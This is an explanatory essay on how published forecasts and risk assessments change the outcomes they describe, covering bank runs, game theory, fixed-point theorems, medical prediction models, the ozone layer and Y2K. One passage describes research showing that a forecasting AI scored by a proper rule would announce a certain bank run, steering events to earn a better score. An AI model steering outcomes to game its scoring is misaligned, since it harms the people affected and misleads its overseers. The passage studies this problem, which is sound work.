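# How publishing a risk assessment can change the risk it describes

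## How a published assessment can change what it describes

A published assessment of a danger is a public claim about how likely some harm is or why it is coming. The people whose actions will determine whether the harm happens can often read the claim, and they may then behave differently. Sociologists, economists and philosophers of science have written about this since at least the 1930s, mostly with examples from banking, farming and elections. The question now also arises with warnings about artificial intelligence, because their readers include the companies and governments they concern. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, whereas talk of a bank's collapse can cause the collapse.

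### A bank and a wheat crop

Merton's example is an invented bank, the Last National Bank, in 1932. It is flourishing, and a large part of its resources is in cash or assets that it can quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday, two dozen men queue to withdraw their savings because they have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so each withdrawal leaves less for the people behind, and the lengthening queue brings in more depositors. By the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton states that it had been sound and would have survived for many years if the rumour had never started.

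Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes the bank run as a repeating sequence. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws. That withdrawal convinces a second depositor, who also withdraws, the two withdrawals convince a third, and so on until the bank fails. To distinguish this kind of failure from the ordinary kind, Biggs asks whether the outcome would change if the depositors' beliefs were different and everything else stayed the same. Millingville's bank would have survived if its depositors had believed it solvent, whereas a bank with debts far beyond its assets would have failed whatever its depositors thought.

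Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, gives a similar example with a published prediction instead of a rumour. An economist whose theories are worthless publishes a prediction that Smith's bank will soon collapse. The customers hear of it and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. The philosopher Roger Buck gave an example about wheat in 1963 as a standard case in the literature, and Harel (2026) returns to it in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and therefore a sharp drop in its price. Growers believe the forecast and put some of their land to other uses. They switch so much land that the oversupply never comes, and the price may even rise a little. The economist need not have been wrong about how much wheat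 the growers had originally intended to plant.

If the economist had not published the forecast, it would have come true. Buck therefore distinguished a *private* forecast, which the people it concerns do not hear about, from a *public* one, which they do. (A fixed-point theorem from 1954 addresses whether the economist could have allowed for the growers' reaction and published a figure that was still correct.) An assessment is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes the outcome it describes more likely, and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes that outcome less likely. Merton discussed the self-defeating kind, which he called a "suicidal prophecy," only in a footnote.

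Neither label is a judgment of the person who made the claim. The wheat economist reasoned well, but the forecast still failed. Whoever started the false rumour about Millingville's bank can cite the bank's closure as proof that the rumour was true all along. Merton thought this second effect especially harmful because experience then seems to confirm the false belief.

### Forecasts, warnings and diagnoses

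Published risk assessments contain several kinds of claim that readers easily confuse. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, taking into account whatever people do in the meantime, such as "the price of wheat will fall by a third this autumn." A *warning* is a claim that harm will follow unless someone acts, such as "the price will fall by a third unless growers sow less." If the growers sow less and the price holds, the forecast was wrong, but the warning may have been correct, since it only concerned what would happen if nobody acted. An editor who shortens the warning to "wheat price to fall by a third" turns it into a forecast, and makes its author look mistaken if the growers listen.

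A *diagnosis of coordination failure* is the claim that actors who would all gain from restraint are not exercising it, because each expects the others not to. For the wheat growers, the diagnosis might be that everyone would earn more if everyone sowed less, but nobody is sowing less, because each grower assumes the neighbours will sow as usual. This describes the present and includes no date or probability, but it can still change what happens next, because a grower who reads it learns something about the neighbours.

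A grower's response to this information is much less obvious than the response to a forecast. One grower may conclude that they all need an agreement. Another may conclude that holding back alone would be foolish, and sow every field. The diagnosis is equally accurate in both cases. A claim that governance is failing, for example that nobody enforces a treaty or that a regulator cannot keep up with an industry, can also prompt different responses. Legislators can take it as a reason to repair the rules, and the firms under those rules can learn from it that their competitors are breaking them with little penalty.

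### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

A diagnosis should affect a self-interested reader differently depending on what that reader would do if it were sure the others would show restraint. The table gives payoffs for two rivals, A and B, in two games. The rivals might be two states deciding whether to build a new weapon, or two firms deciding whether to sell a product before testing it. Each either restrains itself or goes ahead, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

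| Game | A's choice | B restrains itself | B goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A restrains itself | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | A goes ahead | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Assurance game | A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Assurance game | A goes ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by going ahead whatever B does. Going ahead gets A 3 instead of 2 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B goes ahead. The same is true of B, so both go ahead and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had held back.

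The assurance game swaps two of those numbers, so that mutual restraint is worth 3 and going ahead against a restrained rival is worth only 2. A now prefers to restrain itself if B does, and to go ahead if B goes ahead, since restraint on its own earns nothing. Mutual restraint and mutual defection are both stable, and which one the rivals end up in depends on what they expect of each other. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who lose track of each other. *Game Theory*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with this story. Each hunter would prefer half a deer to a whole hare, but one who waits for the deer while the other goes after a hare gets neither.

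The difference matters for publication because A's best choice in the assurance game depends on how likely A thinks B is to restrain itself. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint earns A an average of 3*q*, and going ahead earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. Suppose A puts *q* at 0.6, then lowers it to 0.4 after reading an accurate report of some lapses by B. The value of restraint drops from 1.8 to 1.2, the value of going ahead drops from 1.6 to 1.4, and A switches to going ahead. If B has read a similar report about A, B switches too, and publishing accurate reports of partial restraint has ended the restraint altogether.

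In the prisoner's dilemma the same reports would make no difference to either side's choice. Restraint earns A 2*q* and going ahead earns 1 + 2*q*, so going ahead is always worth exactly one more, however trustworthy B is. Publication can help there only if it moves someone to change the payoffs. A regulator who fined each rival more than 1 for going ahead would make restraint the better choice whatever the other did. (Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, because a rival who goes ahead today can expect retaliation tomorrow.)

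Strictly speaking, a diagnosis that actors fail to cooperate *because each expects the others not to* describes an assurance game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, they would fail to cooperate even if each fully expected the others to cooperate. People who publish such diagnoses often do not settle which game they mean, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which one the actors are in, since the visible behaviour is the same. According to *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), a paper on how argument can help people to cooperate, game theorists have usually modelled the provision of public goods as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If some of those cases are really assurance games, the usual model understates how much a change in expectations could help or harm cooperation.

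### When the claim is true

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. The run on Millingville's bank fits this definition, but an accurate report that rivals are failing to restrain themselves does not, because the rivals were already failing when the report came out. Such a report can be self-fulfilling only in the sense that publishing it makes the failure more widespread, more severe or harder to reverse than it would otherwise have been.

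Biggs had already loosened Merton's condition. He considers police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the police were wrong beforehand to think the crowd violent. But the crowd would have dispersed peacefully if the police had held off, and for Biggs that is enough. He therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality.

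But he also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening and think their belief merely reflects the facts. Many accurate diagnoses do not meet this second condition. Driving on the left in Britain does not count, on his account, because British drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does. Two rivals in an assurance game are much more like the drivers than like the depositors, since each can correctly explain that it is going ahead because the other is.

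Merton argued that a self-fulfilling prophecy ends once people give up the false belief that started it. By that reasoning, proof that the bank was sound would have stopped the run if the depositors had accepted it. But rivals who correctly believe that the other side is going ahead have no false belief to give up. Each needs a reason to expect the other to act differently in future, such as an inspection or a binding agreement, and an accurate description of the present does not provide one.

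### Which effects count

Philosophers have disagreed about how to define the whole phenomenon. As Harel reports it, Buck's 1963 definition has four conditions. First, whether the prediction was true depended on whether its author published it or kept it private. Second, its being public or private was necessary for the people concerned to hold the beliefs that led them to act. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

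In 1973, Romanos dropped the reference to anyone's beliefs. He required only that the way someone formulates and disseminates a prediction be a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec kept the emphasis on dissemination but objected that Romanos required too much certainty, because publication had to be sufficient to bring about the predicted event. In Kopec's counterexample, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Smith is more than 99.9% likely to win. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and a bandwagon effect brings out 18 extra voters for Jones, who is now more than 99.9% likely to win. All ten coins could still fall for Smith, so the broadcast did not guarantee the result. Kopec concludes that a change in the event's probability should be enough, and that such effects come in degrees.

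Harel thinks that a definition that leaves out people's beliefs includes cases it should not. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles will appear in a group of journals with no editors or peer reviewers, then publishes the prediction in one of them, and that extra article makes the total correct. Publishing the prediction made it true, but nobody reacted to it. Harel's definition therefore requires that people believe the prediction and that their response to that belief makes it succeed or fail. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without publication, he instead asks whether the theory predicted correctly before people came to believe it and incorrectly afterwards. His definition also covers physical events. If a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer hears this and invents a way to stop it, the prediction is self-defeating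 even though it came from physics. Merton's comet was unaffected by forecasts only because nobody could change its course.

The comparison over time would work well for a wheat model that economists can check every season, but it is of little use for a danger that arises once, because there are no earlier predictions to compare with. The requirement of belief is also a little too strict. A depositor may think the rumour about the bank is probably false and still withdraw, because other depositors may disagree and waiting is riskier.

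From here on, a *reflexive effect* is a change in the likelihood or size of an outcome caused by people learning of a published claim about it. The idea of a change in probability comes from Kopec. The requirement that the claim reach people and affect what they do is similar in spirit to Buck and Harel. The definition excludes the scholar's extra article, which would have made up the total even if nobody had read it, and includes the case of the cautious depositor.

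### Three views of publication

One view is that warnings help avert the dangers they describe, much as the wheat forecast did, because people who learn of a danger in time take steps against it. A second view is that publishing a danger can make it more likely, especially when the news is that others are not cooperating. True information of this kind can weaken a norm that rests on shared expectations, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a norm hazard. A third view is that publication alone changes little, and that most people who learn of a danger carry on as before unless something also changes their incentives or what they are able to do.

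## Whether an assessment that changes its subject can still be accurate

The wheat economist's forecast failed because it left out the growers' reaction. An economist who knew how they would react could publish a corrected figure, but they would then react to that figure. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce reliable economic forecasts, because any forecast with authority and reach would change the activity it was about. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that influence their own targets, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) date the first formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a paper on price forecasts and Herbert Simon published one on election forecasts. Both papers concluded that a correct public forecast is possible in principle.

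### The theorem of 1954

Suppose a published forecast gives an event probability *p*, and the *response function* R(*p*) is the event's probability once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is correct if *p* = R(*p*), in which case *p* is called a *fixed point* of R. At least one fixed point must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the event's probability jump.

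Simon's argument that a forecast can change the outcome and still be accurate can be shown on a square graph. The published forecast runs along the bottom from 0 to 1, and the outcome that follows runs up the side, also from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. If the outcomes for all possible forecasts form an unbroken line within the square, that line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. It must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct after publication.

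The same reasoning works for any quantity with a lowest and a highest possible value, such as a price. Grunberg and Modigliani also proved a version for several quantities at once, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. But the argument shows only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find one, whether there is more than one, or whether publishing it would do any good.

### Three ways of reacting to a forecast of disaster

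The table shows the risk of a disaster in three invented populations after a forecaster publishes an estimate of that risk. Bold type marks the forecasts that turn out correct.

| Published forecast | People take precautions gradually | A government acts at 50% or more | People do what the forecast leads them to expect of others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | **20%** |
| 40% | **40%** | 60% | 20% |
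| 60% | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | **80%** |

In the first population, the disaster has a 60% chance if nobody publishes anything, and each extra point in the published forecast frightens people into precautions that take half a point off the risk. The response function is R(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who works out the 60% privately and then publishes it will see the risk fall to 30%. Publishing 30% instead would raise the risk to 45%, and publishing 45% would bring it to 37.5%. These corrections halve in size each time and close in on 40%, the only solution of *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. (If each point in the forecast took more than a point off the risk, the corrections would grow instead.)

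The forecaster also has to know how much people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that R depends on this belief, so the correct figure is different for each degree of belief. If people in the first population trusted the forecaster less and reacted half as strongly, R(*p*) would be 0.6 − 0.25*p* and the correct figure would be 48%. If the forecaster overestimated their trust and published 40%, the actual risk would be 50%.

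In this example, an exaggerated forecast reduces the risk more than an accurate one. A forecast of 40% is accurate because it leaves a 40% risk, but a forecast of 60% would leave a 30% risk, and a forecast of 100% would leave 10%. Someone who cared only about preventing the disaster would exaggerate, at least until people noticed.

In the second population, the government acts only if the published figure is at least 50%. If the figure is below 50%, the government does nothing and the risk is 60%, so the figure is too low. If the figure is 50% or more, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%, so the figure is too high. On Simon's square, the line jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, which the theorem's assumption of continuity rules out.

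This forecaster still knows everything there is to know about the risk. No single number is correct, but the forecaster can give two *conditional forecasts*, a 60% risk if the government does nothing and a 10% risk if it acts. Both remain true whatever the government decides after reading them.

The third population resembles the assurance game, in which each side wants to do what it expects the other to do. If the published figure is below 50%, people expect restraint from each other and mostly show it, and the risk is 20%. If the figure is 50% or higher, they expect the worst of each other and the risk is 80%. A forecaster who publishes either 20% or 80% will therefore be right. No further study of the population could show which forecast was better, because publishing either one makes it true. The forecaster's choice helps select the outcome, and accuracy is no reason to prefer the safer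 one.

Palacio-Vera divides the people who produce these patterns into "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, or people who contribute to a common resource only when they think it is in peril. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and so cooperate only if they expect enough others to cooperate. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each error. If a significant share of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe the forecast. If all of them are trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster then mainly needs credibility, because announcing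 the forecast creates the expectation that makes it true.

### Objections to the theorem

Nobody disputes the mathematics of the 1954 theorem, but people do dispute its assumptions, and Harel sorts these disputes by how people react to a forecast. A *weak* reaction is predictable, and the people reacting are not trying to prove the forecaster wrong. Most of the literature concerns weak reactions, for which the theorem can fail only if R is not continuous.

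Several critics have argued that R is often not continuous. Aubert objected in 1982 that a candidate's share of the vote cannot take every value between 0 and 100%. In a town with ten voters, only eleven results are possible, so a forecast of 62.4% can never be correct. Øfsti and Østerberg added in the same year that newspapers round their forecasts and readers do not distinguish 42.88% from 42.9%. Henshel pointed to shops that charge $39.99 instead of $40, presumably because sales drop suddenly at $40. He suggested that the theorem, though logically sound, might apply to nothing.

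These objections are not equally serious. In an electorate of millions, the gaps between possible results are too small to matter, and rounding to a whole percentage point adds an error of about one point if voters otherwise react gradually. Gaps and rounding rule out an exact forecast but still allow a nearly exact one. The probability of a disaster, unlike a vote share, is not limited to certain values. A large jump, such as the one caused by the government's 50% rule, is a serious obstacle because even the best single forecast is far from the truth.

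Even then, a forecaster who is uncertain where the jump lies can publish a forecast that is correct in one sense. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. If the forecaster publishes a risk of about 46%, there is roughly a 29% chance that the government acts, and the overall risk, averaged over the possible thresholds, is also about 46%. The figure correctly describes the forecaster's uncertainty, although the actual risk will be 10% if the government acts and 60% if it does not.

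Harel calls a reaction *strong* if nobody could have predicted it. His main reason for thinking such reactions exist is that people are creative, like the engineer in his asteroid example. No forecaster can write down R if it depends on an invention that nobody has made yet. Grunberg and Modigliani had a partial answer to this. They assumed that a correct private forecast was possible, and argued that anyone who could make one must already know how people form expectations and act on them. Harel concedes that inventions also upset private forecasts, but he thinks publication makes the problem worse because a published forecast can trigger an invention that would otherwise have been very unlikely. This seems especially relevant to forecasts of disaster, since they give people an unusually strong reason to invent something.

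A reaction is *vicious* if the people reacting want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show a coin before the other decides. They agreed that correct public forecasting was impossible in this case but did not think the case mattered in practice. Harel disagrees, and gives the example of a ministry economist who sets a controlled price for wheat and forecasts the supply at that price. Growers who want a higher price deliberately grow less than is profitable for a season. The resulting shortage discredits the economist and strengthens their case for a higher price. Harel notes that shortages often follow price controls, but he acknowledges that there are other explanations and that firms would hide such a plan. His example shows a motive, but he documents no case of growers or firms acting on it.

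Whether a public forecast can be correct also depends on the data behind it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. His main result is that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. A forecaster with more data may therefore be unable to publish a forecast that stays correct.

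### Being right on average

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that accurate public prediction is always possible, without assuming continuity, if the forecaster may choose between figures at random and accuracy is judged over the long run rather than for each forecast. The weakest standard requires only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average. A stricter one, *calibration*, requires that an event happen on about 30% of the occasions when the forecaster says 30%, and so on for other figures. Perdomo's strongest versions require this separately within many groups of cases. The forecaster does not need to know R beforehand but can learn from repeated forecasts and their results, with an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts.

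Suppose the government that acts when the forecast reaches 50% faces the same danger every year, and the forecaster publishes 49% in about 78% of years, chosen at random, and 50% in the rest. The disaster strikes in 60% of the years with a 49% forecast, because the government does nothing, and in 10% of the years with a 50% forecast, because the government acts. Overall, the disaster strikes in just over 49% of years, which matches the average forecast. The forecasts also pass stricter tests, as long as those tests treat 49% and 50% as nearly the same forecast. But a reader who separated the two groups of years would see that neither forecast matched how often the disaster struck.

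In most years, a forecaster who is accurate in this sense has chosen a number just low enough to keep the government from acting, and the disaster happens almost five times as often as it would if the forecaster always published 50%. This kind of accuracy is also impossible for a danger that can arise only once, because there is no long run over which the errors can cancel out.

Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts can be useless. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who chooses randomly between 50% and a figure slightly above it is calibrated in Perdomo's sense, but the event happens about half the time and the forecasts don't help predict when. If the forecaster always said 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time. That forecast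 would be wrong by one point but far more informative.

### Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

The last example suggests that a forecaster can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, finding the pattern in events as they are, from *steering*, pushing events towards a pattern that is easier to forecast. Both reduce errors, and someone who counts only errors cannot tell which has happened.

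Scoring rules, which are formulas for marking probability forecasts, make the incentive precise. A common one squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who said 70% is penalised 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. When forecasts cannot influence events, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. Honest forecasters still expect some penalty, because events are uncertain. For an event with probability *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%.

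Suppose that, for the people who do what the forecast leads them to expect of others, the two correct forecasts are 20% and 90% instead of 20% and 80%. The expected penalty is 0.16 for publishing 20% and 0.09 for publishing 90%, so a forecaster who wants the best score should publish 90% and help to bring the disaster about. The rule gives a lower expected penalty when the outcome is closer to certain, whether the disaster is likely or unlikely, so publishing 5% would score even better if that were also a correct forecast.

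Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied AI systems that only make forecasts, a design some researchers have proposed as safer than systems that act by themselves. They proved that the forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. The population that takes precautions gradually is a mild example. Its only correct forecast is 40%, with an expected penalty of 0.24, but publishing 42.5% lowers the risk to 38.75% and the penalty to just under 0.239. Overstating the danger moves the risk further from 50%, which reduces the penalty by more than the small error adds.

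Their own example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the system forecasts a probability *p*, the actual probability once readers have seen the forecast is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), so the forecast is correct at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected penalty under the squared rule is 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. But if the system announces that a run is certain, the actual probability is 94.6% and the expected penalty is 0.054, the lowest available. A system that only minimised its expected penalty would therefore make that announcement.

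A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as desired, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the outcome responds to the forecast. The rewards then have to vary enormously, perhaps from millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability to a few cents near another. Such a rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest of several correct forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses, the best-scoring forecast differed from the probabilities that followed it by a substantial average distance of 0.10.

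Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. The forecaster fits each new forecast to the results of the previous one, treating those results as fixed. Under suitable conditions the forecasts settle at a fixed point. The starting forecast determines which one they reach, and the procedure does not favour the more predictable one. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% would drift down to 10%, and a first forecast of 70% would drift up to 90%. The procedure can therefore still end in a run, even though it removes the forecaster's incentive to cause one.

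### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a forecast often influences the outcome because doctors use it to decide whom to treat. They use statistical models to predict how long a patient will survive, and may withhold a burdensome treatment from those with poor prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

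A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks good. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 60 of the slow group still survive but only 20 of the fast group do, so deploying the model leads to 20 more deaths within six months. The survival gap between the groups doubles from 20 percentage points to 40. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 (0.5 is no better than chance). A hospital that judged the model by this measure would conclude that it had improved.

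Checking calibration as well would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived, but it would not show whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved, for their simplified setting, that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment made no difference. A model that saves lives will therefore also lose its calibration. If it leads doctors to give high-risk patients an effective treatment, it may even get worse at ranking patients by risk, because those it marked as likely to die now survive, and a hospital might withdraw it for that reason.

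The usual remedy for a model that has drifted is to update it on recent data. In the radiotherapy example, this would make matters worse. The updated model would predict 20% survival for the fast group, the hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and 20% would survive. The forecast would be a fixed point, and every later check would confirm it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because the data a forecast produces never contradict it.

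van Amsterdam and colleagues used hypothetical cases and simulations, not patient records. They assumed that the model adds a single yes-or-no characteristic to a policy that had treated everyone or no one. Their simulations produced harmful models of this kind without extreme treatment effects, but they cannot show how many hospitals use one. For finding out, they recommend an experiment in which some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model and others do not. Comparing the survival of their patients would measure the harm directly.

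King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals". People normally find mistakes in a forecasting method when a forecast fails, so they may miss the mistakes in a forecast that makes itself true. One of their examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. The police send extra patrols there and record more crime than they otherwise would have, so the records match the forecast even if the amount of crime has not changed.

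King and Mertens also describe a 1968 school experiment in which the researchers could detect the effect. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children an intelligence test and told teachers that it had identified pupils about to make remarkable progress. They had picked these children, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others, although later reviewers have cautioned against overstating the size of the effect. Rosenthal and Jacobson knew that the prediction had no basis because they had invented it, but the teachers would have had good reason to think that the test worked.

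## The view that warnings help avert what they warn of

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that people who forecast disasters tend to underrate how hard others will work to prevent them. He called this error *sleepwalk bias* because these forecasters imagine people sleepwalking into a foreseeable catastrophe. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the computer fault expected at the start of 2000. Schubert thought that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe was possible and people prevented it through hard work and ingenuity.

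If this view is right, there is a strong case for publishing risk assessments. People need to know about a danger to prepare for it, and they often deal with it when they learn of it in time. A forecast that turns out wrong because it led people to prevent the disaster was well worth publishing.

### Why forecasters might be too gloomy

Schubert proposed two causes of the bias. One is that extending a trend is much easier than working out how people will respond to it. A forecaster can quickly compare oil consumption with known reserves, but predicting what drillers will invent once the price rises is extremely hard. The other is that people switch between forecasts and warnings, often without noticing, so a claim meant as a warning can later look like a failed forecast.

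Schubert also suggested that people might forecast disaster outright, rather than warn that it will happen if nobody acts, because the forecast may prompt the extra effort that proves it wrong. Everybody knows that people will do something about a serious danger, so a warning about what will happen if nobody acts describes a situation that will never arise, and it gives people little reason to work harder. A forecast that disaster is likely even after everything people can be expected to do is more alarming.

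This is an argument from plausibility, and Schubert gave no data for it. It also works only against warnings with an unrealistic condition. "If we keep to the present plan, the hospitals will run out of beds" describes something that could easily happen, and it tells the planners that their plan is inadequate. A later post that builds on Schubert's, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, urges forecasters to make more conditional predictions, because publishing a flat forecast can change the risk. (The theorem of 1954 shows when a correct figure exists anyway.)

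A reassuring forecast can also prove wrong because people believe it. If forecasters corrected for sleepwalk bias and announced that people would surely prevent the disaster, people might relax and fail to prevent it. Schubert was writing mainly for people who work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future). He told them that they might be too pessimistic, but that it would be dangerous to respond by working less hard.

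However, sleepwalk bias does not by itself show that publishing forecasts is useful. Forecasters could be consistently too gloomy even if nobody read their forecasts, because people also react to dangers they can see for themselves. A driver who sees a fallen tree brakes without needing a forecast of the collision. To judge whether a warning averted a disaster, one has to ask what people would have done without it.

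### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. When CFCs break down there, they release chlorine, which destroys ozone repeatedly without being used up. With less ozone, more of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground. CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year.

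Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) summarise what followed in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. By 1979 scientists were predicting an ozone loss of 15–18% if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere. After a series of reports, an international assessment in 1985 set out a scientific consensus that the chemicals were a serious threat. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica the same year. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit production of the chemicals, then amended it five times. Most production stopped, and manufacturers switched to substitutes.

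Newman and colleagues used a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate what would have happened without the early warning of 1974 or any regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals. In this "world avoided", production of the chemicals grows by 3% a year, much more slowly than it really had been growing. The world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Shortly before 2040, the global average falls below the level that now defines the Antarctic ozone hole. In the 2050s, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere falls almost to zero within about six years, because the air there has become cold enough for the chemical reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer. A simpler model with different chemistry gave similar ozone losses after 2000.

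These figures measure the benefit of ever acting at all, though they are sometimes taken as the benefit of the warning. Without Molina and Rowland, the Antarctic hole would still have opened, and someone would very probably have noticed it and looked for the cause. The regulations would then have come later, perhaps by ten years or more, instead of never. Newman and colleagues did not model a late start, but an earlier study they describe, by Prather and colleagues in 1996, gives some idea of the damage a delay might have done. In that study's scenario, the chemicals grew by 5–7% a year from 1974, and the average global ozone loss reached 10% by 1999.

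Even with this allowance, the ozone case is good evidence for the view. Thinning ozone is invisible, and the worst effects in the model were decades away, so in the 1970s the public and the manufacturers had only the science to react to. The governments that regulated the chemicals also relied explicitly on the published assessments. The case also shows sleepwalk bias, since at least one expert underestimated the response. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did, and put this down to having been "pretty naive about the politics."

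The repair is slow and incomplete. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in ten years, mainly because of the weather. According to ABC News's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Newman estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

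### The year-2000 computer fault

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Programs that calculated pensions or interest payments by subtracting one date from another could then give wrong results or stop working. Companies and governments spent much of the late 1990s finding and repairing such code, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

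Critics object that very little went wrong even in countries that had spent much less, and they usually cite Italy, Russia and South Korea. If the repairs had saved the United States and Britain from a disaster, the countries that neglected them should have had one.

This comparison deserves weight because it is the nearest thing to a control group in any of the three cases, but it is a poor control group. Some of the countries that spent little relied less on computers, so they had less to repair. Others got repairs that somebody else had paid for. When an American software company corrected a program, its customers in Milan could install the corrected version, and the cost would not have appeared in any Italian budget. A better test would compare organisations with similar machines and suppliers, only some of which made repairs.

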